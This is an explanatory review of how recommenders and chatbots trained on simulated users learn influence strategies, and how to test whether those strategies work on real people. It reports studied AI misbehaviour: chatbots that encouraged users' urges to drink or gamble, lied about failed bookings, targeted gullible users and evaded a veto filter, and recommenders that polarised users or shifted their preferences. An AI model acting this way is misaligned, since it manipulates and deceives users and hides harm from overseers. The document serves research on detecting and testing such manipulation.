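# Testing influence strategies found in simulation on human participants

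## Simulated users and the influence strategies learned against them

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or news stories to show a person, and chatbots choose what to write back. Developers can tune both by trial and error, using clicks or ratings as the score. Trial and error on real people is slow, expensive and sometimes harmful, so developers run some of it on simulated users. A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person and responds to what the system shows or writes with a click, a rating or a reply.

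A system trained on simulated users can learn an influence strategy, meaning a pattern of actions that changes what the user chooses, believes or prefers. If changing the user raises the system's score, training may produce such a strategy even though nobody asked for one. Researchers have produced these strategies in simulation several times. Some would be alarming if they worked on people, but only data from people can show whether they do.

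### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, arrange the vocabulary from broad to narrow, roughly as follows:

- Influence is any effect that one party has on another's choices, beliefs or preferences.
- Persuasion is influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist.
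- Manipulation is persuasion that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making.

Persuasion by facts and sound argument falls under the middle term but not the last. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

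Other writers emphasise secrecy, as in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out an objection to requiring secrecy, which is that most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus definition.

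An experimenter can test for influence without settling this dispute. If people who encountered a strategy choose differently from comparable people who did not, the strategy influenced them on any of these accounts. Calling that influence manipulation requires further evidence of how the change came about, which is difficult to collect. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking participants whether a system influenced them can itself push them toward answering yes.

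### The training loop

Most of these influence strategies come from reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021) gives the standard terms. The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it, here mainly the user. The state is the information the agent receives about the environment, such as a record of past recommendations and clicks. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

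With a simulated user, one turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The policy acts. It picks an item or writes a message, given the history so far.
2. The simulated user responds with a click, a rating or a reply. Its internal settings, such as its preferences, may change as well.
3. A formula turns the response into a reward.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely, and the loop starts again.

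An incentive to influence users arises at step 2 if an action can change how the simulated user responds later and the algorithm counts later reward as well as immediate reward. An action that earns little now can then earn more overall by making the user easier to please. A myopic policy, one trained only on the next reward, has no such incentive, although it can still shift users as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with an incentive to influence users may still not learn to influence them, because it had too little data or because training settled on another solution. Researchers therefore have to inspect the policy that training produced.

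### Three kinds of simulated user

What a policy can learn depends on what is inside the simulated user, and researchers have built the inside in three ways.

The oldest way to build a simulated user is to write its rules by hand. The researcher decides what the user likes at the start, how likely the user is to click, and how each item changes later preferences. Every rule is open to inspection, but the policy can discover only influence that the rules make possible.

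A fitted model replaces some of those rules with data. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose training a neural network on records of what past users saw and what they picked. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over current preferences. An assumed choice rule then converts those preferences into a prediction of the next pick. To predict a user's behavior under a new recommender, the researcher samples a pick, appends it to the history and repeats. The records never contain preferences, so the choice rule remains an assumption however much data there is.

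The newest kind of simulated user is a language model told to play a person. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), a small hackathon project, gave language models personality descriptions and had them discuss eight kinds of decision with an assistant. In some runs, the assistant had instructions to steer them toward a bad choice. The simulated users accepted the malicious assistant's recommendation in 36% of scenarios when the conversation ran one extra turn, and in 15% when it did not. That assistant was following a prompt and had not been trained through the loop above. The project does show why the method is appealing, since such a user can hold a conversation on any topic. Only a comparison with real people's replies can show how closely the simulated ones match them.

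### Recommendation: shifting simulated preferences

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a very simple simulation. A recommender offers a simulated user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user is defined by three probabilities, one for clicking on articles from each type of source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. These probabilities change by a single rule, which is that an article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a ceiling of 0.75.

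The recommender learned its policy through Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. For left-leaning users, the policy had three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed which kind of user it was serving. In the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. It spent the second half on left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. Right-leaning users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the rule of change did not affect, got mostly centrist articles.

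This can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the strong left user loses about 0.3 expected clicks at the starting probabilities, but each left-wing article shown after full polarisation gains up to 0.35, and there are about twice as many turns for showing the left-wing articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. A learned policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from that of the policy the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not change preferences. A crude baseline, which recommended at random for ten turns and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar total reward. Tampering was therefore not necessary for a good score, but repeated training runs still produced it.

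Carroll and colleagues used a richer setting to study preference shift, in which a system's own output changes what a user wants. They represent a user's preferences as a direction *u* and each item as a direction *x*. Engagement is the dot product *u·x*, which is high when the two point the same way. The user picks item *x* from a list with probability proportional to *s(x)* · exp(*β u·x*), where *s(x)* is the item's share of the list and *β* sets how predictable the user is. After each pick, the user's preferences shift toward ones that upcoming lists seem likely to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences.

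The researchers also made *β* depend on users' preferences, so that users in two regions of the preference space behaved more predictably than users elsewhere. Predictable users yield more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving users into those regions. The RL recommender drew a whole cohort into one region, and the myopic recommender caused a milder shift of the same kind. The figures below are totals per session, averaged over 1,000 sessions.

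| Measure | Myopic | RL | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The same picks, valued by the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The same picks, valued by preferences formed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The RL recommender got the most engagement, but its users came to choose things that would have had no value to them at the start. The researchers trained the penalised version to score well on all three rows at once. It got somewhat less engagement and avoided most of the shift in what users valued.

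In both experiments, the researchers built the susceptibility to influence into the simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule, drawing on field research on social media, and they describe it as greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentives, and that they cannot guarantee the same results with real users. The experiments show that if users change in these ways, ordinary training can produce a system that exploits those changes without being instructed to. They provide no evidence on whether real people do change in these ways.

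### Conversation: optimising for simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on a chatbot, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In most settings, a second copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down. They updated the chatbot on those labels, then repeated the process with new conversations.

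The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, each only one or two exchanges long:

- In therapy-like chats, users described an urge to drink, gamble, steal or the like, and rated the chatbot highly for supporting it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool always failed and the user could not see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim success, to carry on as though nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
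- In advice chats, users wavered over a harmful act, such as trying smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political chats, it learned to agree with users' views however extreme they were.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy setting harder to exploit by letting only 2% of users reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful answers to that 2% and appropriate ones to nearly everyone else. In these runs, background notes described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent, but in a follow-up with equal numbers of exploitable and ordinary users, a favourite colour was enough for the chatbot to tell them apart. When the opening messages gave no cue and the chatbot had to rely on the conversation, 75% of conversations with exploitable users turned harmful, compared with 20% of those with ordinary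 users.

Filtering out bad training examples helped in some settings but backfired in the booking chats. When another language model vetoed harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.

In the therapy chats that Williams and colleagues ran, the simulated user only gave a rating, so the experiment measured approval and not any change in belief or conduct. In the advice chats, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely the user was to go through with the harmful act, and the program drew the outcome at random from that estimate. The "influence" in the advice chats is therefore one language model's guess about how persuasive another is. The simulation also made harmful acts turn out pleasantly, which raised later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and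 that they ran no experiments with real users, which they judged costly and ethically difficult.

Their defence is that the simulation need not represent most people. If even a small minority rates chatbots this way, training could find it. This seems right as an argument that the risk exists, but it doesn't show how large the minority is or whether its members would act on what the chatbot told them.

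### Transfer, and why it can fail

An influence strategy transfers if it changes people in the same direction as it changed the simulated users, each compared with a suitable group not exposed to the strategy. It might fail to transfer for at least three reasons.

A strategy learned against simulated users may exploit a simulator artifact, which is a response that the simulated users give and real people do not. Training treats reward from an artifact like any other reward, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. For example, if real readers did not polarise as Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, the second phase of their recommender's strategy would lose clicks.

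A policy can also drive a simulated user into situations that the user model's training data never covered. A fitted model learns from histories that earlier recommenders produced, so it has to extrapolate when a new policy produces different ones. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders would reduce this problem.

Finally, people may notice an influence and change how they respond over repeated encounters, whereas a simulated user with fixed rules applies the same rules every time. In their work on defining manipulation, Carroll and colleagues observe that someone unaware of an influence may fail to resist it, which suggests that awareness could make resistance easier.

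Simulation can also make a recommender look safer than it is. Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised RL recommender on their fitted model, then ran it on the hand-written users that the model imitated. They scored its picks by the preferences users would have formed under random recommendations. The fitted model estimated a score of 1.48, but the true score on the hand-written users was −1.83. The fitted model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it badly understated how far the unpenalised one would shift its users' preferences. This happened even though the model had the correct choice rule and the users were themselves simulated.

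## Stating what is to be tested and choosing a test

The question "does it work on people?" is too vague to test, because a strategy can work in one sense and fail in another. Researchers can split it into four claims, each of which could turn out to be false. Take the recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained, which showed simulated left-leaning readers right-wing articles so that they would click on more left-wing articles later. For that recommender, the claims would be:

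- Effect: after a session with the learned policy, real left-leaning readers click on left-wing articles at a higher rate than comparable readers who had a session with a different policy.
- Size: the rate rises by as much as it did in simulation.
- Order: if one policy gets more clicks than another from simulated readers, it also gets more clicks from real ones.
- Tactic: the right-wing articles cause the rise, so a session without them would not produce it.

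If the size claim is true, so is the effect claim. Apart from that, one claim can be true while another is false. For example, the effect claim would be true and the tactic claim false if real readers clicked on more left-wing articles only because the second half of the session made those sources familiar.

### How one claim can hold while another fails

An effect in simulation is weak evidence of an effect in people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review attempts to replace experimental participants with language models. In the largest attempt, Cui and colleagues reran 156 published studies. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects but, depending on the model, also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulated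 user that responds to almost everything will make almost any strategy look effective. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports worse agreement. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one.

A simulation can put effects in the right order and still get their sizes badly wrong. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed and surveyed 1,052 US adults, then prompted a language model to imitate each of them. The people and their simulated counterparts took part in the same five experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones, but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. Someone could have used that simulation to decide which effect to study first,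 at least if five experiments are any guide, but not to estimate how much harm a strategy would do.

The order claim has clearly failed in robotics. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran nine navigation programs on a real robot in a laboratory and in a 3D scan of the same rooms. Success rates in simulation and reality correlated at only 0.18. Some programs had learned to cut corners by sliding along simulated walls, which a real robot cannot do because it stops when it hits something. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. Rankings have also differed between simulated and human users in dialogues about evacuation.

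Pearson correlation measures order unreliably when the policies perform about equally well in reality, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out. A rank correlation tests a claim about order more directly. Another option is to weight each ranking mistake by the real difference between the two policies, so that swapping two policies that perform almost equally well counts for little.

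The tactic claim is the easiest to get wrong, because a test can show that a strategy works even when a plausible explanation of why it works is wrong. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert instruction to argue for one side. One version of the prompt instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another gave it a goal but instructed it not to deceive. A comparison group read flip cards that favoured one side.

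In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second. Under both prompts, the model influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four outcomes. The two prompts did not differ significantly, so the higher rate of manipulative tactics had no detectable added effect. This result does not show that the tactics are ineffective in general, because the manipulative prompt did better on some outcomes in the other two domains.

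Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with participants changing their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Testing whether a tactic affects people's views would require randomizing whether the model uses it.

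Relying on simulated users can lead researchers to choose the wrong tactic to test. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models give less weight than people do to emotional appeals and more to signals of credibility. A policy trained on such users could learn to cite credentials that don't persuade real people. Claims about combinations of tactics are even riskier. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects in Cui and colleagues' project, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

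### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio puts a number on the size claim. It is the effect measured on people divided by the effect measured in simulation:

*T* = (*H*₁ − *H*₀) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

*H*₁ is the average outcome among people who encounter the learned policy, and *H*₀ is the average among people in the comparison condition. *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the corresponding averages for simulated users.

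Suppose a shopping assistant learns to steer customers towards a premium plan. In simulation, 60% of customers choose the plan when the assistant uses the learned policy and 40% when the assistant is neutral, an effect of 20 percentage points. Among human participants the figures are 46% and 41%, an effect of 5 points. The transfer ratio is 5/20 = 0.25, so a quarter of the simulated effect carried over. A ratio of 1 would mean that the whole effect carried over, 0 that none of it did, and a negative ratio that the strategy made people less likely to choose the plan.

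The ratio can also exceed 1. In one task that *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses* covers, people rated themselves and their peers 1.71 points apart, while the median simulated gap was 0.63, giving a ratio of 2.7.

A ratio should be reported with a confidence interval. If the 95% confidence interval for the human effect were 1 to 9 points, and many simulation runs had given a precise estimate of the simulated effect, the interval for *T* would be 0.05 to 0.45.

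The ratio is misleading when the simulated effect is close to zero. With the same human effect, the ratio would be 10 if the assistant had raised simulated purchases by half a point, and −10 if it had lowered them by half a point. It is then better to report the two effects separately. Park and colleagues' inflation factor is the inverse of the transfer ratio, so it has this problem when the *human* effect is close to zero. In one of their five experiments, the human effect was 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from no effect. A simulation based only on demographics gave 0.23, nominally almost six times the human effect. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses* excludes such cases and still finds that 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human one.

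Both effects also have to be on the same scale, because dividing a change on a 10-point scale by a change on a 5-point scale gives a meaningless number. Researchers often put effects on a common scale by dividing each one by the standard deviation of its own group's answers, but this distorts the ratio if simulated users' answers vary less than people's, as they tend to. On general survey questions, the standard deviation of answers from Park and colleagues' demographic simulations was 0.70 times that of the participants' answers. If simulated users in an influence experiment varied as little, a strategy that moved both groups by one point would appear to have a transfer ratio of 0.70 instead of 1.

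Ceilings cause a similar error. If 90% of people already choose the premium plan with a neutral assistant, the strategy can add at most 10 points, so the ratio cannot exceed 0.5 however persuasive the assistant is. A strong comparison condition also shrinks the measured effect. In Akbulut and colleagues' health conversations, the flip cards took the form of focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model looked weakest there. The simulated and human comparison conditions therefore need to match, or the ratio will partly reflect the difference between them.

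### Five tests

Screening compares simulated users' replies with those of real people in the same situations. Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under an earlier policy, the logging policy, to estimate how a new policy would perform. A replay runs the trained policy, unchanged, on human participants. A tactic experiment switches one element of the strategy on or off at random. A live trial randomly assigns users of a real service to different versions of it.

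| Test | Claim it can settle | Cost | Risk to participants | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening against real replies | None of the four, but it can show that a strategy depends on a simulator artifact | Low; existing records may be enough | Very low; nobody encounters the strategy | Realistic replies can go with wrong effects |
| Off-policy evaluation | Effect, size and order, for outcomes in the logs | Low for anyone with access to suitable logs | No new exposure, but a risk to privacy | Actions the logging policy rarely took; unrecorded beliefs and tastes |
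| Replay | Effect and size; order, if it includes several policies | Moderate to high | Participants encounter the whole strategy | Which part of the strategy did the work; behaviour outside the study |
| Tactic experiment | Tactic | Moderate to high; each tactic adds conditions | Moderate; researchers can choose harmless topics | Whether the policy's own mix and timing of tactics has the same effect |
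| Live trial | Effect, size and order in ordinary use | Highest; needs a working service | Highest; many users, who may not know about the trial | Causes of the effect; anything the service does not record |

Screening can miss errors in an estimated effect because the effect is the difference between ratings with and without the strategy. If simulated users rate a chatbot 2 points too high in both conditions, their ratings are inaccurate but the estimated effect is correct. If they rate it half a point too high with the strategy and half a point too low without it, their ratings are more accurate but the estimated effect is one point too high.

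Simulated answers can be realistic and still give poor estimates of an intervention's effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small language models answer as each participant in an experiment where 59,508 people in 62 countries encountered one of 11 climate interventions or none. Estimated effects were barely more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Li and Ji also picked the prompt that best matched people who had seen no intervention, as a careful developer without experimental data would. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, and in the worst case it raised the error from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. Larger models may do better, but a developer could not tell from the realism of their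 answers.

Scores computed from logs can fail to reflect influence at all. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, using simulations where they could turn preference changes on or off. A recommender that showed everyone the most highly rated items scored about the same on past data as one that recommended at random. Once running, it earned much higher ratings than the random one because exposure shifted users' preferences towards the topics it showed. When preferences were fixed, the two performed equally well. The accuracy scores could not reflect the shift because the past data was collected before it happened.

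A replay is most informative when only the user changes. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated customer in 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent and scoring. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers, who were too cooperative and seldom pushed back when it made mistakes. But the people were playing customers from written instructions, so even this comparison doesn't show what changes when someone's own money is at stake.

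### The order of testing, and when to stop

It makes sense to begin with the tests that expose nobody. Screening comes first, then off-policy evaluation if suitable logs exist. A replay follows, then a tactic experiment if the replay shows an effect worth explaining. A live trial comes last, if at all. Li and Ji similarly advise using simulated experiments to choose among candidate designs before running human studies.

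If screening shows that real people do not give the particular response the strategy depends on, such as the polarised clicks in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, that is a reason to stop. The next step would be to repair the simulator and retrain. A general lack of realism is a weaker reason to stop, because realism is only loosely related to whether the simulated effects are accurate.

If a replay rules out any effect large enough to matter, that is a reason to stop testing. A large effect can also be a reason to stop, because a developer who finds that a policy manipulates participants already has grounds to withdraw it, and a live trial would mostly harm more people. Live trials are for policies that might be acceptable to deploy but whose performance in ordinary use is still unknown.

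Some strategies are too dangerous to test with a replay. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage users to act on urges to drink or gamble, and nobody should try that on people who have such urges. A tactic experiment could test the same kind of encouragement on a harmless choice. The effect claim about the original chatbot would remain unresolved, but that is a reasonable tradeoff.

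Writing about recommendation quality, Krauth and colleagues argue that success in simulation is no "carte blanche" for claims about the real world, whereas failure in simulation is strong evidence of failure outside it. The claim about failure is weaker for influence, because a simulated user whose preferences cannot change will never reveal a strategy for changing them.

### What to fix in advance

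Training searches through many strategies, and the researcher then picks out the interesting ones, so whatever the simulation turns up is exploratory. The human test has to be confirmatory if it is to settle anything. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data. For an influence strategy, the plan should fix five things:

- The policy version. Researchers should save the trained policy along with its prompts and settings, and stop it from learning during the study. If it runs on a company's model, they should record the exact version, since Park and colleagues warn that a closed model's behaviour may change between versions. The simulated users need the same treatment, or nobody will be able to reproduce the denominator of the transfer ratio.
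- The primary outcome. Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes in each of three domains, and the pattern differed between them. With twelve results to choose from, a researcher could support almost any story.
- The comparison condition. The plan should give its exact content and say why it matches the one in simulation.
- The exclusion rules. These state whose data the researchers will drop, for example people who leave halfway through or fail an attention check. It helps to write the rules as code and try them on pilot data. Akbulut and colleagues had to revise their results on individual tactics after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.
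- The result that would count as refutation.

Researchers most often leave the last item vague. A non-significant result does not refute the effect claim, because the study may have been too small. The plan should name the smallest effect that would matter and count the claim as refuted if the whole confidence interval falls below it. The study needs enough participants to make that outcome possible. The size claim also needs a threshold. If the shopping assistant's developers had claimed that at least half of the simulated effect would carry over, an interval of 0.05 to 0.45 for that fraction would refute the claim, even though the assistant does influence people. For an order claim, the plan should name the pairs of policies and the margin below which a swap does not count. A tactic claim fails if the strategy works about as well without the tactic, within a margin stated in the plan.

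An analysis added after preregistration can still be useful if readers know that it was added later. Park and colleagues preregistered their core analyses but disclose that they added the combined interview-and-survey simulation and the measures of distortion later. Their finding that simulated effects were 4.9 times too large depends on both additions, so it still needs independent confirmation.

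## Checking the simulated users against real replies before recruiting anyone

Suppose a sales assistant has learned to push hard because simulated customers show interest when it does. Screening would check whether real customers in past sales conversations also showed interest when they were pushed hard.

### The teacher-forced probe

A teacher-forced probe compares a simulated reply with a real one at the same point in the same conversation. "Teacher-forced" means that the recorded conversation supplies the history, so the simulated user never continues from its own earlier replies. The researcher does the following:

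1. Take a recorded conversation with a known outcome, such as whether the customer paid, and cut it off just before one of the person's replies.
2. Give the simulated user everything up to the cut, plus any profile it normally receives, and have it write the next reply.
3. Score the real reply and the simulated reply with the same instrument, which can be a human coder or a language model with a fixed set of labels.
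4. Subtract the real score from the simulated score.
5. Repeat this at other points and in other conversations, then compare the average difference between groups. The groups might be people who eventually paid and people who did not, or replies to a sales pitch and replies to a neutral question.

Scoring both replies with the same instrument cancels out errors that affect them equally, but not errors that depend on writing style. If the instrument scores curt messages as hostile and only real people write curtly, the real replies will score as more hostile than the simulated ones even when they are not.

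The probe also tests only one reply at a time, so it cannot detect small errors that build up over a conversation. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, pairs this kind of test with one in which the simulated shopper acts freely for a whole session.

### Simulated customers who stay interested

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) applied the probe to records of 2,790 conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, in which a language-model sales agent talked with parents seeking a partner for an adult child. A payment followed in 793 of the conversations. These parents were deciding whether to spend their own money, unlike the participants who played customers for Zhou and colleagues.

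Chen probed 374 of the conversations at up to three points each. A language model assigned every reply to one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The depth bias is the simulated stage minus the real stage, averaged over a conversation. A positive value means the simulated customer sounded closer to buying than the real one.

The depth bias was +0.09 for customers who eventually paid and +0.40 for those who did not. Among customers who did not pay, 25.1% of real replies were resisting, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real replies were considering, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked "How much?"

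The simulated buyers, which Chen describes as nearly exact, have a small average bias because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. They were 0.20 and 0.28 stages too keen at the early and middle probes, then 0.20 stages too reluctant at the last one. For non-buyers, the bias grew from 0.25 to 0.50 over the conversation.

For screening an influence strategy, the most useful results are those that Chen split by what the agent had just done:

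| Agent's previous move | Considering: real | Considering: simulated | Resisting: real | Resisting: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |
| Answer to an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 29.8% |

In simulation, "considering" replies were 70.5 points more common after a pitch than after a neutral question, but in reality they were only 41.8 points more common. Neither figure isolates the effect of pitching, because the agent may have pitched to customers who already seemed interested. The gap between the figures is still evidence of an error in the simulated customers, since the real and simulated replies follow the same histories. A policy trained on these simulated customers would probably learn to pitch too much.

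The study is a preprint by one author about one firm. No human coder checked the language model's labels, and the pitch figures come from only 161 replies. The parents' indirect refusals may also be specific to this setting. However, the gap between buyers and non-buyers was similar when Chen used a different company's model to simulate the customers, and when Chen changed the model that assigned the stages.

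### A prompt that seemed not to work

Chen also tried to fix this by telling the simulated customer that real parents may be uninterested or impatient and may not answer. The overall depth bias fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but the gap between non-buyers and buyers hardly changed, from 0.304 to 0.285, because the simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen and the simulated buyers were now too reluctant. Chen concludes that the prompt made simulated customers more reluctant in general, rather than only those who should have been.

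This conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. Suppose that at some point in a conversation, half of customers write "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and do buy. A perfect simulator would produce each reply half the time, whichever kind of customer it was compared with. Its replies would be too keen for non-buyers and too reluctant for buyers, with no bias overall. The prompted simulator's results roughly fit this pattern.

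Splitting the replies by the agent's previous move largely avoids the problem, because the simulator already has that move as input when it generates a reply. Chen reports this split only for the original prompt, so it is unclear whether the new prompt corrected how the simulated users respond to pitches.

Telling the simulated user how the conversation ended would create a different problem. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) points out that the ending depends partly on what the agent does later. A simulated customer told that they will not buy may refuse no matter how well a new agent performs. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated success rate stays at 0.5 even after the agent improves.

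### Replies to agreement and disagreement

A chatbot that learns to flatter exploits how users react when it agrees with them. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this reaction on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The study took conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and compared the user's real next message with simulated ones. A message counted as push-back if the user disputed what the assistant said or insisted on their own position.

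| Source of the reply | Push-back after a challenge | Push-back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna (main simulator) | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The main simulator pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with it. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a position that another model judged incorrect, the simulator pushed back 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. The simulator was often correcting the mistaken belief it was supposed to hold.

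Because of this error, a policy trained to avoid push-back from this simulator would gain little from flattering mistaken users, and a developer might wrongly conclude that flattery was not a risk. Chen's simulated customers had the opposite problem: they made pressure look more effective than it is.

Huang's results also illustrate how a simulator can match real users on average and still respond wrongly to pressure. Real users pushed back about 14% of the time, averaged over the two situations. A simulator that pushed back 14% of the time in each situation would match that average, even though its rate of push-back did not depend on whether the assistant agreed with it. When Huang gave the main simulator examples of real replies, its overall rate of push-back moved closer to that of real users, but the difference between the two situations stayed near zero.

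Another prompt told the simulator to rely only on knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This produced a difference of 12 points, close to the 10-point difference among real users in the same sample. The simulator still disputed about half of the challenges it had reason to think were wrong. Since the prompt named the reaction Huang was measuring, the improvement may only show that the simulator followed the instruction.

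These findings come from one author, and the assistant's stance in the conversations was not randomised. Language models did the labelling, and when a different model judged 100 conversations, the main simulator's shortfall in push-back disappeared. The main simulator also often wrote things like "I meant ...", which did not count as push-back even when it amounted to insistence. Huang estimates that counting this insistence would shrink the shortfall from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

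Researchers who control the system can change its behaviour instead of searching logs for variation. *ConvApparel* (2026) is a dataset of people's conversations with good and bad clothing recommenders. A simulated user passes its "counterfactual validation" if it becomes more frustrated and critical with the bad recommender, as people did.

### Scoring the same policies on several simulated users

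Records of real replies may not contain the tactic a policy has learned. In that case, researchers can freeze the policy and run it on simulated users that work in different ways. If it beats a comparison policy with only one of them, the advantage may be an artifact of that simulated user. Including a policy that should not work on anyone also helps.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, included such a policy. Their naive persuader just repeated one sentence in every turn, stating that the claim under discussion was true or false. They compared it with five leading language models on 27 debate topics, using three simulated targets:

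- a language model with an ordinary prompt and a starting belief;
- a language model whose prompt also described how the belief related to others;
- a Bayesian network, which stores related beliefs as probabilities. A language model split each message into separate claims, a formula updated the probabilities, and a language model wrote the reply.

The naive persuader ranked second of six with the ordinary language model, first with the model that had the description, and last with the Bayesian network. On one topic, GPT-5 moved the ordinary model's belief from 0.027 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the naive persuader moved it to 0.92. Training against either language model could therefore reward simple repetition.

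Human participants talked only to GPT-5 and never encountered the naive persuader, so nobody knows how people would have ranked the six, and we can't conclude that the Bayesian network was right. The network's formula also gave more weight to claims with stronger rhetoric, which probably limited the effect of bare assertion by design.

Moore and colleagues compared the three simulated targets with people on one topic. They started each target from a participant's initial beliefs and measured how far its final beliefs were from those of another participant with similar initial beliefs. The average errors were 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both language models, which are too close to show which target's ranking to trust.

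Agreement between simulated users is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Wrong Together* (2026) notes that models may agree because they share an error. This happened in Chen's study, where simulated customers built on Claude and on DeepSeek overstated non-buyers' interest by almost the same amount, 0.40 and 0.43 stages. If the simulated users all come from language models trained to be helpful, a policy that works on all of them may be exploiting that helpfulness. A better test uses both a language model and a hand-written or fitted model.

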